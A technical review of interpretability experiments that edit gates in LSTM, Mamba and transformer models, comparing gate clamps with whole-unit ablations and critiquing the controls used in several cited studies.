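| Cell content c | 21.28% |
| Input gate j | 100% |
| Candidate i | 100% |
| Output gate o | 100% |
| Output h | 100% |

Unlike the edits to units 776 and 988, the clamps on f and j are true gate edits. Clamping the forget gate had little effect, even though the network remembers its plans, because most of the memory bypasses the cell. The previous output h feeds into the next step's i, j and o, and this loop preserves the plan. A weak effect from clamping the forget gate therefore does not show that an LSTM lacks memory. Taufeeque and colleagues did find one use for the forget gate, in the channels that build up the next move, and clamping it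 in only one round out of three might understate this role.

The 100% for j shows that the network can't play if its input gates stop responding to the game. But editing every input gate at once can't show what any particular gate does, and if the network solves nothing, the result doesn't show which ability it lost.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the inputs to one channel. Suppose one box has to move right from a square, and another box has to move down from the same square later. A long-term channel stores the later move. Until the first push, the short-term "right" channel sends a strong negative signal to the input gate j of the short-term "down" channel and keeps it inactive. Once the box has moved right, that signal disappears, the gate opens, and the stored move can pass into the short-term "down" channel.

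This is the clearest description in these studies of a gate's specific function, but it too comes from adding up the signals that reach the gate. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to intervening on the gate when they deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. In a level with two equally good paths, both plans then stayed active instead of one suppressing the other. Those connections lead to i, f and o as well as to j, so the deletion confirms that the channels compete but doesn't show that the input gate determines which plan stays active.

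## Gate edits in Mamba state-space models

The clamps in the Sokoban network covered every channel at once, whereas Jiang and Zhang labelled a fraction of the units in each Mamba language model they studied. They edited the timestep gate Δ of those units and, in separate runs, silenced the same units' output. Each edit covered a whole labelled set, from 251 heads to about 96,000 channels, so the results describe groups of gates rather than individual gating units.

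### The state sink

Transformers often place a large share of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers usually attribute this "attention sink" to the rule that attention weights must sum to one. Mamba has no such rule, but Jiang and Zhang found that Δ rises sharply at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the special start-of-text token. They call this the state sink.

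A large Δ clears the old state and writes in the new token, which would make sense where one passage ends and another begins. It makes less sense at the start of a text, where the state is still empty and a large Δ can only write the start token more strongly.

To find the units involved, Jiang and Zhang ran each model on 30 Wikipedia documents. For every unit, they averaged the input to the softplus over each of four kinds of token, including start tokens, newlines and punctuation, and subtracted the unit's average over other tokens. They labelled a unit a start specialist if the difference exceeded 0.5 for start tokens alone, and dual if it exceeded 0.5 for exactly two kinds of token.

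| Model | Units | Start specialists | Dual units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 36,864 channels | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 327,680 channels | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 3,072 heads | 8.2% | 26.9% |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 5,120 heads | 5.0% | 35.4% |

They chose a threshold of 0.5 because softplus(0.5) is about 0.97, which they treat as the gate being "on". But they apply the threshold to the difference between a head's average pre-softplus values on start tokens and on other tokens. A head that averages −3.4 on start tokens and −4 on other tokens therefore qualifies as a specialist, although its timestep only rises from 0.018 to 0.033.

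### Editing Δ and silencing the output

Jiang and Zhang used six interventions:

- "delta_zero" puts a zero into the computation of Δ.
- "delta_median" replaces Δ with its median.
- "gate_zero", "gate_one" and "gate_mean" act on the block's other gate, which multiplies the result just before output, and set it to zero, one or its average.
- "u_zero" zeroes the signal that this output gate multiplies, with the same result as "gate_zero".

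The table shows how many nats each edit to the start specialists added to the loss on the first eight tokens after the start token, and to the loss at positions where the next token is a newline.

| Model | Tokens scored | Δ zeroed | Δ at its median | Output silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | After start | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| | Newlines | 0.93 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | After start | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
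| | Newlines | 0.03 | 3.03 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | After start | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| | Newlines | −0.08 | −0.03 | 3.74 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | After start | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |
| | Newlines | 0.16 | 0.16 | 7.32 |

In the larger Mamba-2 model, silencing the 254 specialist heads did far more damage than either edit to their Δ, both after the start token and at newlines. In Mamba-1, zeroing Δ did nearly as much damage after the start token as silencing the output. Zeroing Δ in the same number of random channels had almost no effect there.

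Much of this difference probably comes from where "delta_zero" sets the value to zero, rather than from the architectures themselves. In Mamba-1 it does so after the softplus, which makes the timestep zero. A channel's state starts empty and so stays empty for the whole text, making the edit almost a whole-unit ablation. In Mamba-2 the edit comes before the learned bias is added, so each head keeps a fixed, nonzero timestep. Zeroing Mamba-2's timestep after the softplus would also leave the heads' states empty, and would probably do nearly as much damage as silencing their output.

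The median edit gives a fairer comparison because it removes the gate's response to the input without emptying the state. After the start token, it raised the loss by 0.30 and 0.39 nats in the two Mamba-1 models and by 0.09 and 0.03 nats in the two Mamba-2 models. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the edited sets covered 19% to 29% of the channels in Mamba-1 but only 5% to 8% of the heads in Mamba-2.

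At newlines, the larger Mamba-1 model shows the opposite pattern. Holding Δ at its median raised the loss by 3.03 nats, about five times as much as silencing the channels did. This may be a case of spoofing, because a channel that normally clears its state at a newline could keep passing on stale content when its timestep is fixed, while a silenced channel passes on nothing. Jiang and Zhang draw no conclusion about Mamba-1 from the newline results, because editing random channels did more damage than editing the specialists in three of the comparisons.

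### What the small effect in Mamba-2 means

These predictions depend very little on whether the selected heads' Δ varies with the input. The effect isn't quite zero, since the 95% interval for zeroing Δ at newlines in the larger model is 0.06 to 0.27 nats.

The edit left most of the larger Mamba-2 model's gates unchanged, including those of all 1,810 dual heads, each of which responds to two kinds of token. If a rise in Δ at boundaries does something useful, those heads may have continued to do it. The small effect is therefore consistent with the edited gates doing nothing useful at boundaries, but also with other gates doing the same job.

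Jiang and Zhang acknowledge that silencing the output doesn't identify the pathway involved. They also added the comparison between Δ and output during revision, so it wasn't among their registered predictions.

The 7.32-nat figure also depends heavily on the text. When Jiang and Zhang repeated the output edit on a sample of the Pile, which includes code, web pages and books, the loss rose by only 1.64 nats at newlines and by 2.39 after the start token. They suggest that the heads had learned a regular structure that newlines follow in Wikipedia articles. The increase after the start token is therefore the safer measure of how much these heads matter, and it is still far larger than any effect of editing their Δ on the Wikipedia text.

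Forcing the output gate to a constant is also a true gate edit, and it produced the largest effects in the study. In Mamba-1, "gate_one" fixes the gate at silu(1), or about 0.73. After the start token, applying this edit to the specialists raised the loss by 26.62 nats more than applying it to random channels in the 130M model, and 19.94 nats more in the 2.8B model. Jiang and Zhang interpret this as a sign that the channels' effect runs through Mamba's gating. But a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only about 10.8 nats, so the edit must have made the model confidently wrong. Holding thousands of gates open could do that by sending later layers many signals that the gates normally block, even if the gates' usual values carry little information.

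### Other heads do as much damage

Jiang and Zhang then tested whether the start specialists were the only heads that mattered. They assembled a second set of the same size from the heads with the highest activation. The two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads in the larger model and 11 of 251 in the smaller one. Jiang and Zhang silenced the output of each full set, the shared heads alone, and each set without the shared heads. The table shows how much more each intervention raised the loss, in nats, than silencing random sets of the same size.

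| Heads silenced | 1.3B, after start | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, after start | 2.7B, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

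The most active heads did at least as much damage as the specialists in every column. The overlap doesn't fully explain this, because in each column at least one of the two remainders still did more damage than random heads. Jiang and Zhang conclude that their original method found "a circuit, not the circuit".

The evidence for the labels is weaker in the smaller model. Its 240 specialists outside the overlap did less damage than random heads, so all of the specialists' excess damage came from the 11 heads that both methods picked. In a separate set of comparisons at newlines, the smaller model's specialists had an excess of 3.11 nats with the label threshold at 0.5, but −1.70 nats with it at 0.4. In the larger model, the excess was positive at all five thresholds tested.

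Dual heads are by definition separate from the specialists, and they seem to function differently too. In the larger model, silencing the dual heads lowered the newline loss by 0.87 nats, while silencing the specialists raised it by 7.50. Silencing both sets together raised it by 9.36, more than the 6.63 obtained by adding the separate effects. After the start token, silencing both sets raised the loss by 4.16 nats, less than the sum of 4.81. Damage beyond the sum can be a sign of redundancy, but here it appeared only for newlines. All of these edits silenced outputs, so they show that different groups of heads can matter, but not whether different groups of gates do.

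### Finding a fact in a long text

The specialists also mattered for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact at one of three depths in a text of 1,024 tokens and tested whether the model could supply it at the end. A trial succeeded if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats, a threshold equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 5%. The intact 2.7B Mamba-2 and 2.8B Mamba-1 models each succeeded in all 30 trials. Both failed every trial when the specialists' output was silenced, but still succeeded in all 30 when one random set of the same size was silenced instead.

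As a stricter control, Jiang and Zhang silenced the same number of non-specialist units in each layer, choosing those with the largest average input to Δ. Mamba-2 still succeeded in all 30 trials, so its earlier failure depended on which heads were silenced, not just on how active their gates were. Mamba-1 failed in all 30, so its collapse can't be attributed specifically to the start specialists, since other strongly activated channels were just as important.

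The experiment silenced outputs and did not test Δ, so it doesn't show whether the gates have any role in retrieval.

### Does sharing a gate cause the trouble?

Jiang and Zhang propose that labels like theirs become unreliable when a model "gates more coarsely than it computes". Mamba-1 has a separate Δ for each channel, so one channel can specialise in start tokens and another in newlines. In Mamba-2, the channels in a head share one Δ, so the head may have to respond to several kinds of boundary. The work would then be spread over overlapping groups of heads that no single selection method fully identifies.

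Mamba-2 might show fewer start specialists only because coarse measurement blurs them. To test this, the researchers divided each layer of the 2.8B Mamba-1 model into random groups of up to 64 channels and labelled each group by its average Δ. Groups of 64 give 80 groups per layer, which matches the number of heads per layer in the larger Mamba-2 model. The share of start specialists stayed at 29% to 30%, compared with 5% in Mamba-2, so averaging alone doesn't reproduce the Mamba-2 pattern. However, random groups of channels that learned separate gates are a poor substitute for a head whose channels learned to work with a shared gate. The groups of 64 in a layer also tended to get the same label, because each group's average was close to the average for the whole layer. The two models also differ in state size and training data.

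The second control was Pythia, a family of ordinary transformers. In four Pythia models, Jiang and Zhang silenced the attention heads that gave the start token more than 10% of their attention. This raised the loss by 0.59 to 2.22 nats more than silencing random heads did. Only 2% to 12% of heads were dual, and silencing those had little effect. The researchers take this as evidence that the problem doesn't arise without coarse gating. But an attention head also applies a single weight to a whole vector of values, much as a Mamba-2 head applies a single Δ to all its channels. If sharing a multiplier were enough to cause the problem, Pythia should have shown it too.

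Mamba-1 is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its channels have separate gates, but in the retrieval test, removing either of two different sets of channels caused an equally severe drop in performance. The best test would compare two models with the same data, size and state, one with a shared Δ per head and one with a separate Δ per channel.

### Gate edits that decide retrieval

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, found a task in which Δ's response to the input matters a great deal, despite the small effects in Mamba-2 described earlier. They gave two Mamba-2 models, of 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name to look up, followed by a long list of names and ten-digit phone numbers. Because the name came first, the models could in principle store only the number they needed, but they often failed. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more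 than doubled the 8B model's accuracy on long lists.

Yarden and colleagues then recorded Δ at the ten digits of the right number when the entry was marked, and inserted those values into a run on the unmarked list. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked list. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. The increase is more informative, since a disruptive edit can easily lower accuracy but is unlikely to raise it. Multiplying the existing gate values at those ten digits by a large enough constant also brought accuracy close to 100%, and a small enough constant brought it close to zero.

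These are strictly gate edits, but they change many units at once. The edit covered all 128 heads in every layer of each model, including all 56 layers of the 8B model. When Yarden and colleagues patched only the first layer, then the first two, and so on, the gains built up gradually over the early and middle layers. Patching the layers' whole input, which also changes what they write to the state and read from it, produced a similar curve, so most of the benefit seems to come from Δ. Probes suggest that the unedited model fails because the token's representation doesn't show that an entry is relevant until several layers in, and the gates don't reflect this until several layers later. By then, the token has already passed through some of the layers that should have stored the number.

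This result is compatible with the small effects Jiang and Zhang measured. They fixed Δ in 5% to 8% of the heads and scored predictions near boundaries, while Yarden and colleagues changed Δ in all the heads at the tokens that held the answer. With Δ fixed, a model may still be able to predict a newline but not select which of 150 phone numbers to keep.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found a similar dependence on the task in MambaVision-T, an image classifier that combines Mamba blocks with attention. They froze Δ's input to the softplus at its average for each position in the image. Doing this in one block at a time lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points in five of the six Mamba blocks. Doing it in all six lowered accuracy by 0.15 points, and using a single average for all positions lowered it by 0.54. Disabling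 the six blocks' output reduced accuracy by 3.90 points. In this model, Δ behaves much like a fixed schedule that depends on position and hardly at all on the image.

The same method sharply reduced a 130M-parameter Mamba language model's ability to recall earlier tokens. Kousar and Zia gave the model 256 random tokens and then the same tokens again, so it could predict the second copy only by using its memory of the first. The intact model's loss was 5.81 nats lower on the second copy than on the first. Freezing Δ's input at its average in all 24 layers reduced this advantage to 0.50 nats, while using a separate average for each position reduced it to 2.70 nats.

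The loss on the first copy rose by less than 0.7 nats in both cases, but this is a weak check for general damage because random tokens are unpredictable and the intact model's loss of 12.75 nats was already worse than uniform guessing. Mamba also computes two other quantities from the input, which determine what the state takes in and what the model reads out of it. Freezing either one also removed nearly all of the advantage. Copying therefore depends on Δ responding to the input, and at least as much on the other two doing so.

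Kousar and Zia also tested a stricter control than random units. They replaced a whole block's output with its average, then compared the damage with that from an equally large disturbance at the same place, made by shuffling the change among the block's channels. In MambaVision-T, the two did almost the same damage on average, so most of the harm from removing one block reflected how sensitive the network was to disturbance at that point. Jiang and Zhang silenced as many random heads as specialists but did not match the size of the disturbance, so their output edits may have the same problem.

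### Separating writing from forgetting

Raising Δ both shrinks the old state, through the multiplier exp(Δ·A), and strengthens the new input. When Yarden and colleagues raised Δ at the digits of a phone number, they wrote the number into the state more strongly and erased more of the entries before it, and either effect could have helped.

Doubling A can separate the two effects of doubling Δ, because it changes the old state's multiplier in exactly the same way but doesn't change how strongly the new input is written. If doubling Δ at the ten digits restored retrieval and doubling A there didn't, the stronger writing would be the likely cause. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) compares scaling A with scaling Δ as ways to help Mamba handle texts longer than those it was trained on. An existing method, MambaExtend, learns constant factors for Δ in each layer while keeping the model's weights fixed,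 and the paper applies the same procedure to A. These factors apply throughout a text, so scaling by them tests a layer's overall timescale, not its response to particular tokens.

Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, also changed the decay of pretrained Mamba models, but then fine-tuned them to call software tools. Changing the strength of the decay could raise or lower how often the models hallucinated, and a weaker decay than the pretrained one could improve performance. Because the other weights could adapt during fine-tuning, the experiment shows how decay affects what a model learns, but is weaker evidence of what decay did in the original model.

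### Edits near the gate

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, multiplied what they call "delta-sensitive" parts of Mamba's activity by 2 or 5 and reported an average improvement of 8.27% across several models and benchmarks. The edit scales that activity without setting Δ, so it isn't a gate edit, despite the name. They selected the parts by how much their activity varied, a criterion that wasn't very selective, since 668 of 768 candidates in the 130M model qualified.

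Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, grouped Mamba's features by their learned rate of decay, which depends on A. They then blocked the information each group carried from the subject of a factual sentence, such as "Beats Music", to the last token, where the model has to supply the answer. Blocking the slowest-decaying third of the features did about as much damage as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third did little or no damage. This fits the idea that slow decay lets features carry facts across a sentence. But the edit removed the features' contribution and left their decay unchanged, so it is a whole-unit ablation restricted to the route from the subject to the last token.

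Blocking information from the first token to the last had a strong effect on GPT-2, but Endy and colleagues found no comparable bias toward the first token in the Mamba models, which included Falcon-Mamba-7B. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, rewrote that model's computation as a set of attention-like weights and found that these concentrate on the first token, increasingly so in later layers. The weights show which tokens could influence a prediction, and the blocking experiment suggests that factual recall depends little on the first token. Neither study measured the state sink, which is a rise in Δ. A model could have a high Δ at the first token even if its later predictions didn't depend on the information that token added to the state.

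## Gate edits in transformers

A transformer has a gate in every feed-forward neuron, so the language model OLMo-7B has 352,256 gates. As with Mamba, most researchers have edited these gates in groups. Many of the edits also remove more than the gate, because setting a SwiGLU neuron's gate to zero removes the neuron's entire output.

### What a neuron's weights suggest about its gate

A SwiGLU neuron's gate, input and output weights (w_gate, w_in and w_out) are all directions in the same space. Gerstner and Schütze compare them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They count two directions as aligned if the cosine is above 0.5 and as opposed if it is below −0.5, which gives six classes of neuron:

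| | Gate weights aligned with or opposed to output weights | Gate weights roughly perpendicular to output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights aligned with output weights | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Input weights opposed to output weights | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Input weights roughly perpendicular to output weights | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens a concept already present in the representation, and a depletion neuron weakens it. In the conditional classes, the gate responds to a different direction, so this effect depends on a further condition. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose input and output weights both represent the word "review", while its gate weights represent the expectation that a verb comes next.

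Suppose w_in · x is 2, meaning "review" is already a candidate. If the model predicts a verb and the gate's weighted sum is 3, the gate's value is 2.86. The neuron then adds 5.7 times its output weights, which makes "review" more likely. If the weighted sum is −4, the gate's value is −0.07 and the neuron has almost no effect.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write to a direction that they also read. More than 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons, which are most common in the early-middle layers.

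A neuron's gate and input weights can detect the same concept even if they are perpendicular. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both directions can use them as two separate checks for whatever (1, 1) represents, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" when both its gate and its input weights detect signs of "well". It was most active on "Oh" in a text that continued with ", well".

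The weights alone don't show whether a gate sets a separate condition or checks the same concept a second time. Editing the gate could help distinguish the two. If the gate of a neuron that promotes "review" checks whether a verb is expected, clamping it open should make the neuron promote the word even where no verb would fit. If the gate is a second check for the same concept, clamping it open should make the neuron promote the word on weaker evidence. Gerstner and Schütze plan to run ablations but report none. They chose their example neurons partly because those neurons were easy to interpret.

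### Removing the negative values

One example depends on silu's dip below zero. A depletion neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer has output weights that point away from the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" less likely. After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate is slightly negative and the input is positive. Their product is negative, so the neuron subtracts weights that point away from "again" and makes the word more likely.

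The gate and input of a gated neuron can each be positive or negative, and the neuron can behave quite differently in each of the four combinations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for analysing gated neurons that takes all four into account.

Setting the gate to zero only when it is negative would test the "again" example. If the explanation is right, "again" should become less likely after "once", while the neuron should still suppress the word elsewhere.

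*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes a gate edit on a small subset of neurons that map pairs of similar inputs to very different negative values. The pairs often involve determiners and prepositions, such as "the" and "of". The edit sets the gate's weighted sum to zero whenever it is negative. This also sets the gate's value to zero, a change of at most 0.28.

Even this small change weakened the model overall and disrupted its grammar. The extra loss fell mainly on the words that hold a sentence's structure together. The same edit in random neurons left grammar largely intact, as did a control matched for perplexity (e raised to the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text in general). The second control matters more because it makes a general decline in the model unlikely to be the only reason grammar suffered.

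The edit still silences a neuron on every token where its gate would have been negative, so it doesn't test the gate alone. It also doesn't show that the differences among the negative values matter. Replacing each gate's negative values with their average would test that, because it would keep the gate negative on those tokens but remove the differences.

### Removing the large positive values

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports the effects of three edits to gate values above 0.62 in small language models. The models had 9 million and 30 million parameters and were trained from three random starting points at each size. Each edit applied to every gate in the network at once, without retraining. The table shows how much each edit raised the loss, in nats.

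| Gates above 0.62 | 9M model | 30M model |
|---|---|---|
| Held at 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Lowered smoothly towards zero | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Set to zero | 0.40 | 0.96 |

In the 30M model, setting the large gates to zero reduced the probability of the correct token by about 62%, while capping them reduced it by about 11%. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from switching neurons off when their gates were most open. The model depended much less on how far those gates exceeded 0.62.

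Only 5% of the gate values in the 30M model were above the threshold, but the neurons' outputs in those cases made up 55% of the total squared size of their outputs. Editing those few values can therefore remove more than half of the neurons' output by this measure. A control matched only for the number of edited values would not account for this.

Other models in the study were trained from the start with a gate that rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. Their final loss was within about 0.12% of the SwiGLU models' loss, slightly lower at 9M parameters and slightly higher at 30M. The trained SwiGLU models rely on large gate values only because they learned to use them. This comparison covers only very small models, and the 9M models predicted text poorly, with a loss of 5.7 nats.

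### Gates that respond to emotions and languages

Other researchers choose gates by the inputs the gates respond to. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that help speech models recognise a speaker's emotion. They used four models, recordings in 12 languages and five categories: anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral.

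The researchers measured how often each neuron's gate was positive while the model processed speech expressing each emotion. For each emotion, they selected the 0.5% of neurons with the clearest preference for it. Their main method combined evidence from eight languages, and they kept four others for testing.

Each edit either set a gate's value after the silu function to zero or multiplied it by 1.5. A specificity score compares the effect of editing one emotion's neurons with the average effect of editing the sets for other emotions. For example, if disabling the anger neurons lowers accuracy on angry speech by 20 percentage points, and disabling the other sets lowers it by 3 points on average, the score for anger is −17. The table averages these scores over emotions and languages.

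| Model | Gates set to zero | Gates multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | −9.92 | 4.45 |
| Kimi-Audio | −17.60 | 6.95 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −8.03 | 6.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −7.07 | 3.47 |

The comparison is a good one because Zhao and colleagues chose the sets for the other emotions in the same way and made them the same size. The improvement from amplifying the gates is also informative because arbitrary damage would rarely make a model better at recognising one particular emotion. The effects carried over to the four languages not used in the selection. The results for fear were weaker and more variable, and in some languages the models could hardly recognise fear even before the edits.

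Zhao and colleagues applied both edits to the gate, but neither tests the gate separately, because multiplying the gate by any factor multiplies the neuron's output by the same factor. The results show that these neurons matter for recognising emotions, but not that their gates are responsible. An experimenter could test the gates by replacing their values on angry speech with those from neutral speech while leaving the signals unchanged.

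Selecting neurons by their gates still has a practical advantage. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares using the gate's value and using the neuron's output to find neurons specific to one language. Gates were positive about 25% of the time, and roughly three times as often for the most active language as for the least active one. Outputs were positive about 50% of the time in every language, because a negative signal reverses the gate's sign. Counting positive values can therefore reveal language differences at the gate that are almost invisible in the output.

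The same paper controls for the size of the edit. Patching the selected neurons with average values moves each of them by about 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. Moving random neurons in the same layers equally far had no language-specific effect, so the size of the change doesn't explain the effect of patching the selected neurons.

### Five neurons that break a model

Editing very few units can have drastic effects. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5-7b and InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b. They ranked the units in each model by importance, then masked them, starting with the most important, until the model collapsed. They defined collapse as a rise in perplexity of at least tenfold in one step, together with captions that no longer match the images.

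Masking the same five units in gate_proj, the layer that computes the gates' weighted sums, was enough to make LLaVA collapse on all ten categories of image. For pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.20 to about 8,800. Three of the units were in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of the 32-layer model. Masking five random units had a negligible effect.

These are the closest results here to single-unit edits, but they are whole-unit ablations, because masking a gate_proj unit silences its neuron.

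Masking four units in down_proj also caused a collapse, raising perplexity on the dog pictures to about 14,400. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro conclude that down_proj is more vulnerable than gate_proj. But the two kinds of unit are hard to compare. A gate_proj unit belongs to one of a layer's 11,008 neurons, while a down_proj unit is one of the 4,096 numbers in the layer's output, each combining contributions from all the neurons. Both sets lie in layers 1 and 30, so they may well be parts of the same mechanism.

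InstructBLIP seemed far more robust. It collapsed only after the researchers masked between 1,200 and 10,600 gate_proj units, or between 1,000 and 14,400 down_proj units, depending on the category. In two of the ten categories, collapse required masking more down_proj units than gate_proj units.

### Is InstructBLIP really tougher?

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro attribute the gap to the models, pointing out that InstructBLIP also resists jailbreaks better. But resisting a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, doesn't require a model to keep working with neurons missing.

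A simpler explanation may be that the researchers ranked units differently for each model. They used activation size for LLaVA and activation size multiplied by the gradient for InstructBLIP. The gradient estimates how much the loss would change if the activation changed slightly.

Gradients can badly underestimate the importance of a very large activation. Before each block, a transformer rescales the token's representation to a standard size. Suppose the representation is just two numbers, 1,000 and 1. Dividing both by their combined size, √(1,000² + 1²), gives about 1 and 0.001. Removing the first number raises the rescaled second one from 0.001 to 1. But multiplying the first number by its gradient gives an estimated change of only about 0.001, because small changes to a number that large barely affect the result. Ranking units by this estimate could place a critical unit far down the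 list.

The counting method would then exaggerate the difference. It masks units from the top of the ranking down, 100 at a time, so the count includes every harmless unit ranked above the last critical one. If InstructBLIP also had five critical units and the last was ranked 1,150th, the count would be 1,200.

Results from text-only models support the idea that the ranking rule matters, since a poor ranking can evidently make a fragile model look robust. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activity changed. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, masking the top three to seven units made the models collapse. When they ranked units by gradient or activation size instead, masking as many as 1,000 raised perplexity only modestly.

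However, ranking by activation size also failed in those models, so it might not find a small critical set in InstructBLIP either. Ranking both models' units by both rules would settle the question. The current figures for LLaVA and InstructBLIP don't reliably measure their relative robustness.

### One critical unit or the whole set

Qin and colleagues tested 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a set of 3 to 45 units and showed that removing them together raised perplexity at least tenfold. Most of these units were in down_proj and so were not gates. In Llama-3.2-1B, the set had four units, and they masked every possible combination of them.

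| Critical units masked | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | – |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.39 |

The separate effects of masking the four units add up to about 0.09 nats, while masking them together had an effect about 125 times as large. Testing the units only one at a time would have shown almost no effect.

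Accuracy can stay high until just before such a collapse. The critical set in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has three units. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one unit masked and 46% with two. "Paris" was still the top answer in both cases, but its probability fell to 0.0005% with all three masked.

The results in the table fit better with units that can substitute for one another than with the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe. If each unit depended on the other three, masking any one should have stopped the circuit from working.

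Another experiment suggests what the units might provide. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors instead of masking them. The model's normal perplexity was 5.54.

| Activations multiplied by | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of every activation did much less harm than setting the activations to zero. If the units carried detailed information about the text, reversing their signs should have been very damaging. The model seems to depend mainly on having values of large magnitude in those positions. This would make sense if those values acted mainly through rescaling, because −1,000 shrinks the other values in a representation exactly as much as 1,000 does.

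The critical units also stayed the same across text types and in five languages, which again suggests that they have a general structural role. The huge increase from masking may therefore be mostly spoofing, because later layers receive a representation with proportions that never occurred in training.

Qin and colleagues argue against explanations based on rescaling. They removed the rescaling steps of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time, and masking the critical units still produced a perplexity of at least 66,000. But each test left all the other rescaling steps in place, so these tests don't rule out rescaling as an explanation.

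This study's evidence about gates is harder to use. The paper describes the effect of masking units in up_proj and gate_proj as mild. The effect was smaller than a collapse, but masking the ten highest-ranked units still raised perplexity in Llama-3.2-1B from 17.9 to 73.6. That is a 1.4-nat increase in loss, which divides the probability of the right token by about four. A second table, labelled as the result of masking random gate_proj units, repeats the same figures, so one of the two tables must be mislabelled or copied by mistake. Without a reliable random control, we can't tell from this result whether the highest-ranked gates matter more than others.

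### Gates on attention heads

Qiu and colleagues compared models trained with and without sigmoid gates on their attention heads. That comparison shows whether gating helps a model learn, whereas editing a trained model's gates would show how that model uses them.

With one gate per head, setting the gate to 0 is the same as removing the head. Clamping it at 1 could be an even more extreme change. Suppose a gate is at 0.02 on nine tokens out of ten and at 0.5 on the tenth. A clamp at 1 makes the head's output 50 times as large as usual on most tokens but only twice as large on the rest. The experiment would mostly test how the model responds to head output that the gate normally suppresses.

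Clamping the gate at its average of 0.068 is milder, but it makes the head's output 3.4 times as large on most tokens and reduces it to about 14% of its usual size on the others. Two edits can separate these effects. Raising the gate to its average only where it is normally lower tests whether the model needs the head's output to stay small on those tokens. Lowering the gate to its average only where it is normally higher tests whether the model needs the head's contribution.

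Multipliers that researchers attach to heads from outside, as in a method called Causal Head Gating, can't answer these questions.

### Gating without gates

Ordinary attention can also learn to do what a gate does. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024), Traylor, Merullo and colleagues trained a small transformer on a task based on human working memory experiments. Neuroscientists use "gating" to mean how the brain controls what enters working memory and what it later retrieves.

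The task has two memory registers, each holding one symbol. At each step, the model receives an instruction, a register and a new symbol, and has to output whether the new symbol matches the one in that register. The instruction "store" then replaces the register's content with the new symbol, while "ignore" leaves it unchanged. The model therefore has to find the last symbol stored in the given register, skipping any that came with "ignore".

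The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each and no feed-forward neurons. It answered every test question correctly, while the best simple rule the researchers tried reached 80%.

An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing the current position's query vector with the earlier position's key vector. A closer match produces a larger weight. In the trained model, the first layer gathered each step's instruction, register and symbol into one position. The second layer gave 86.8% of its attention to positions with a "store" instruction and 0.4% to those with "ignore".

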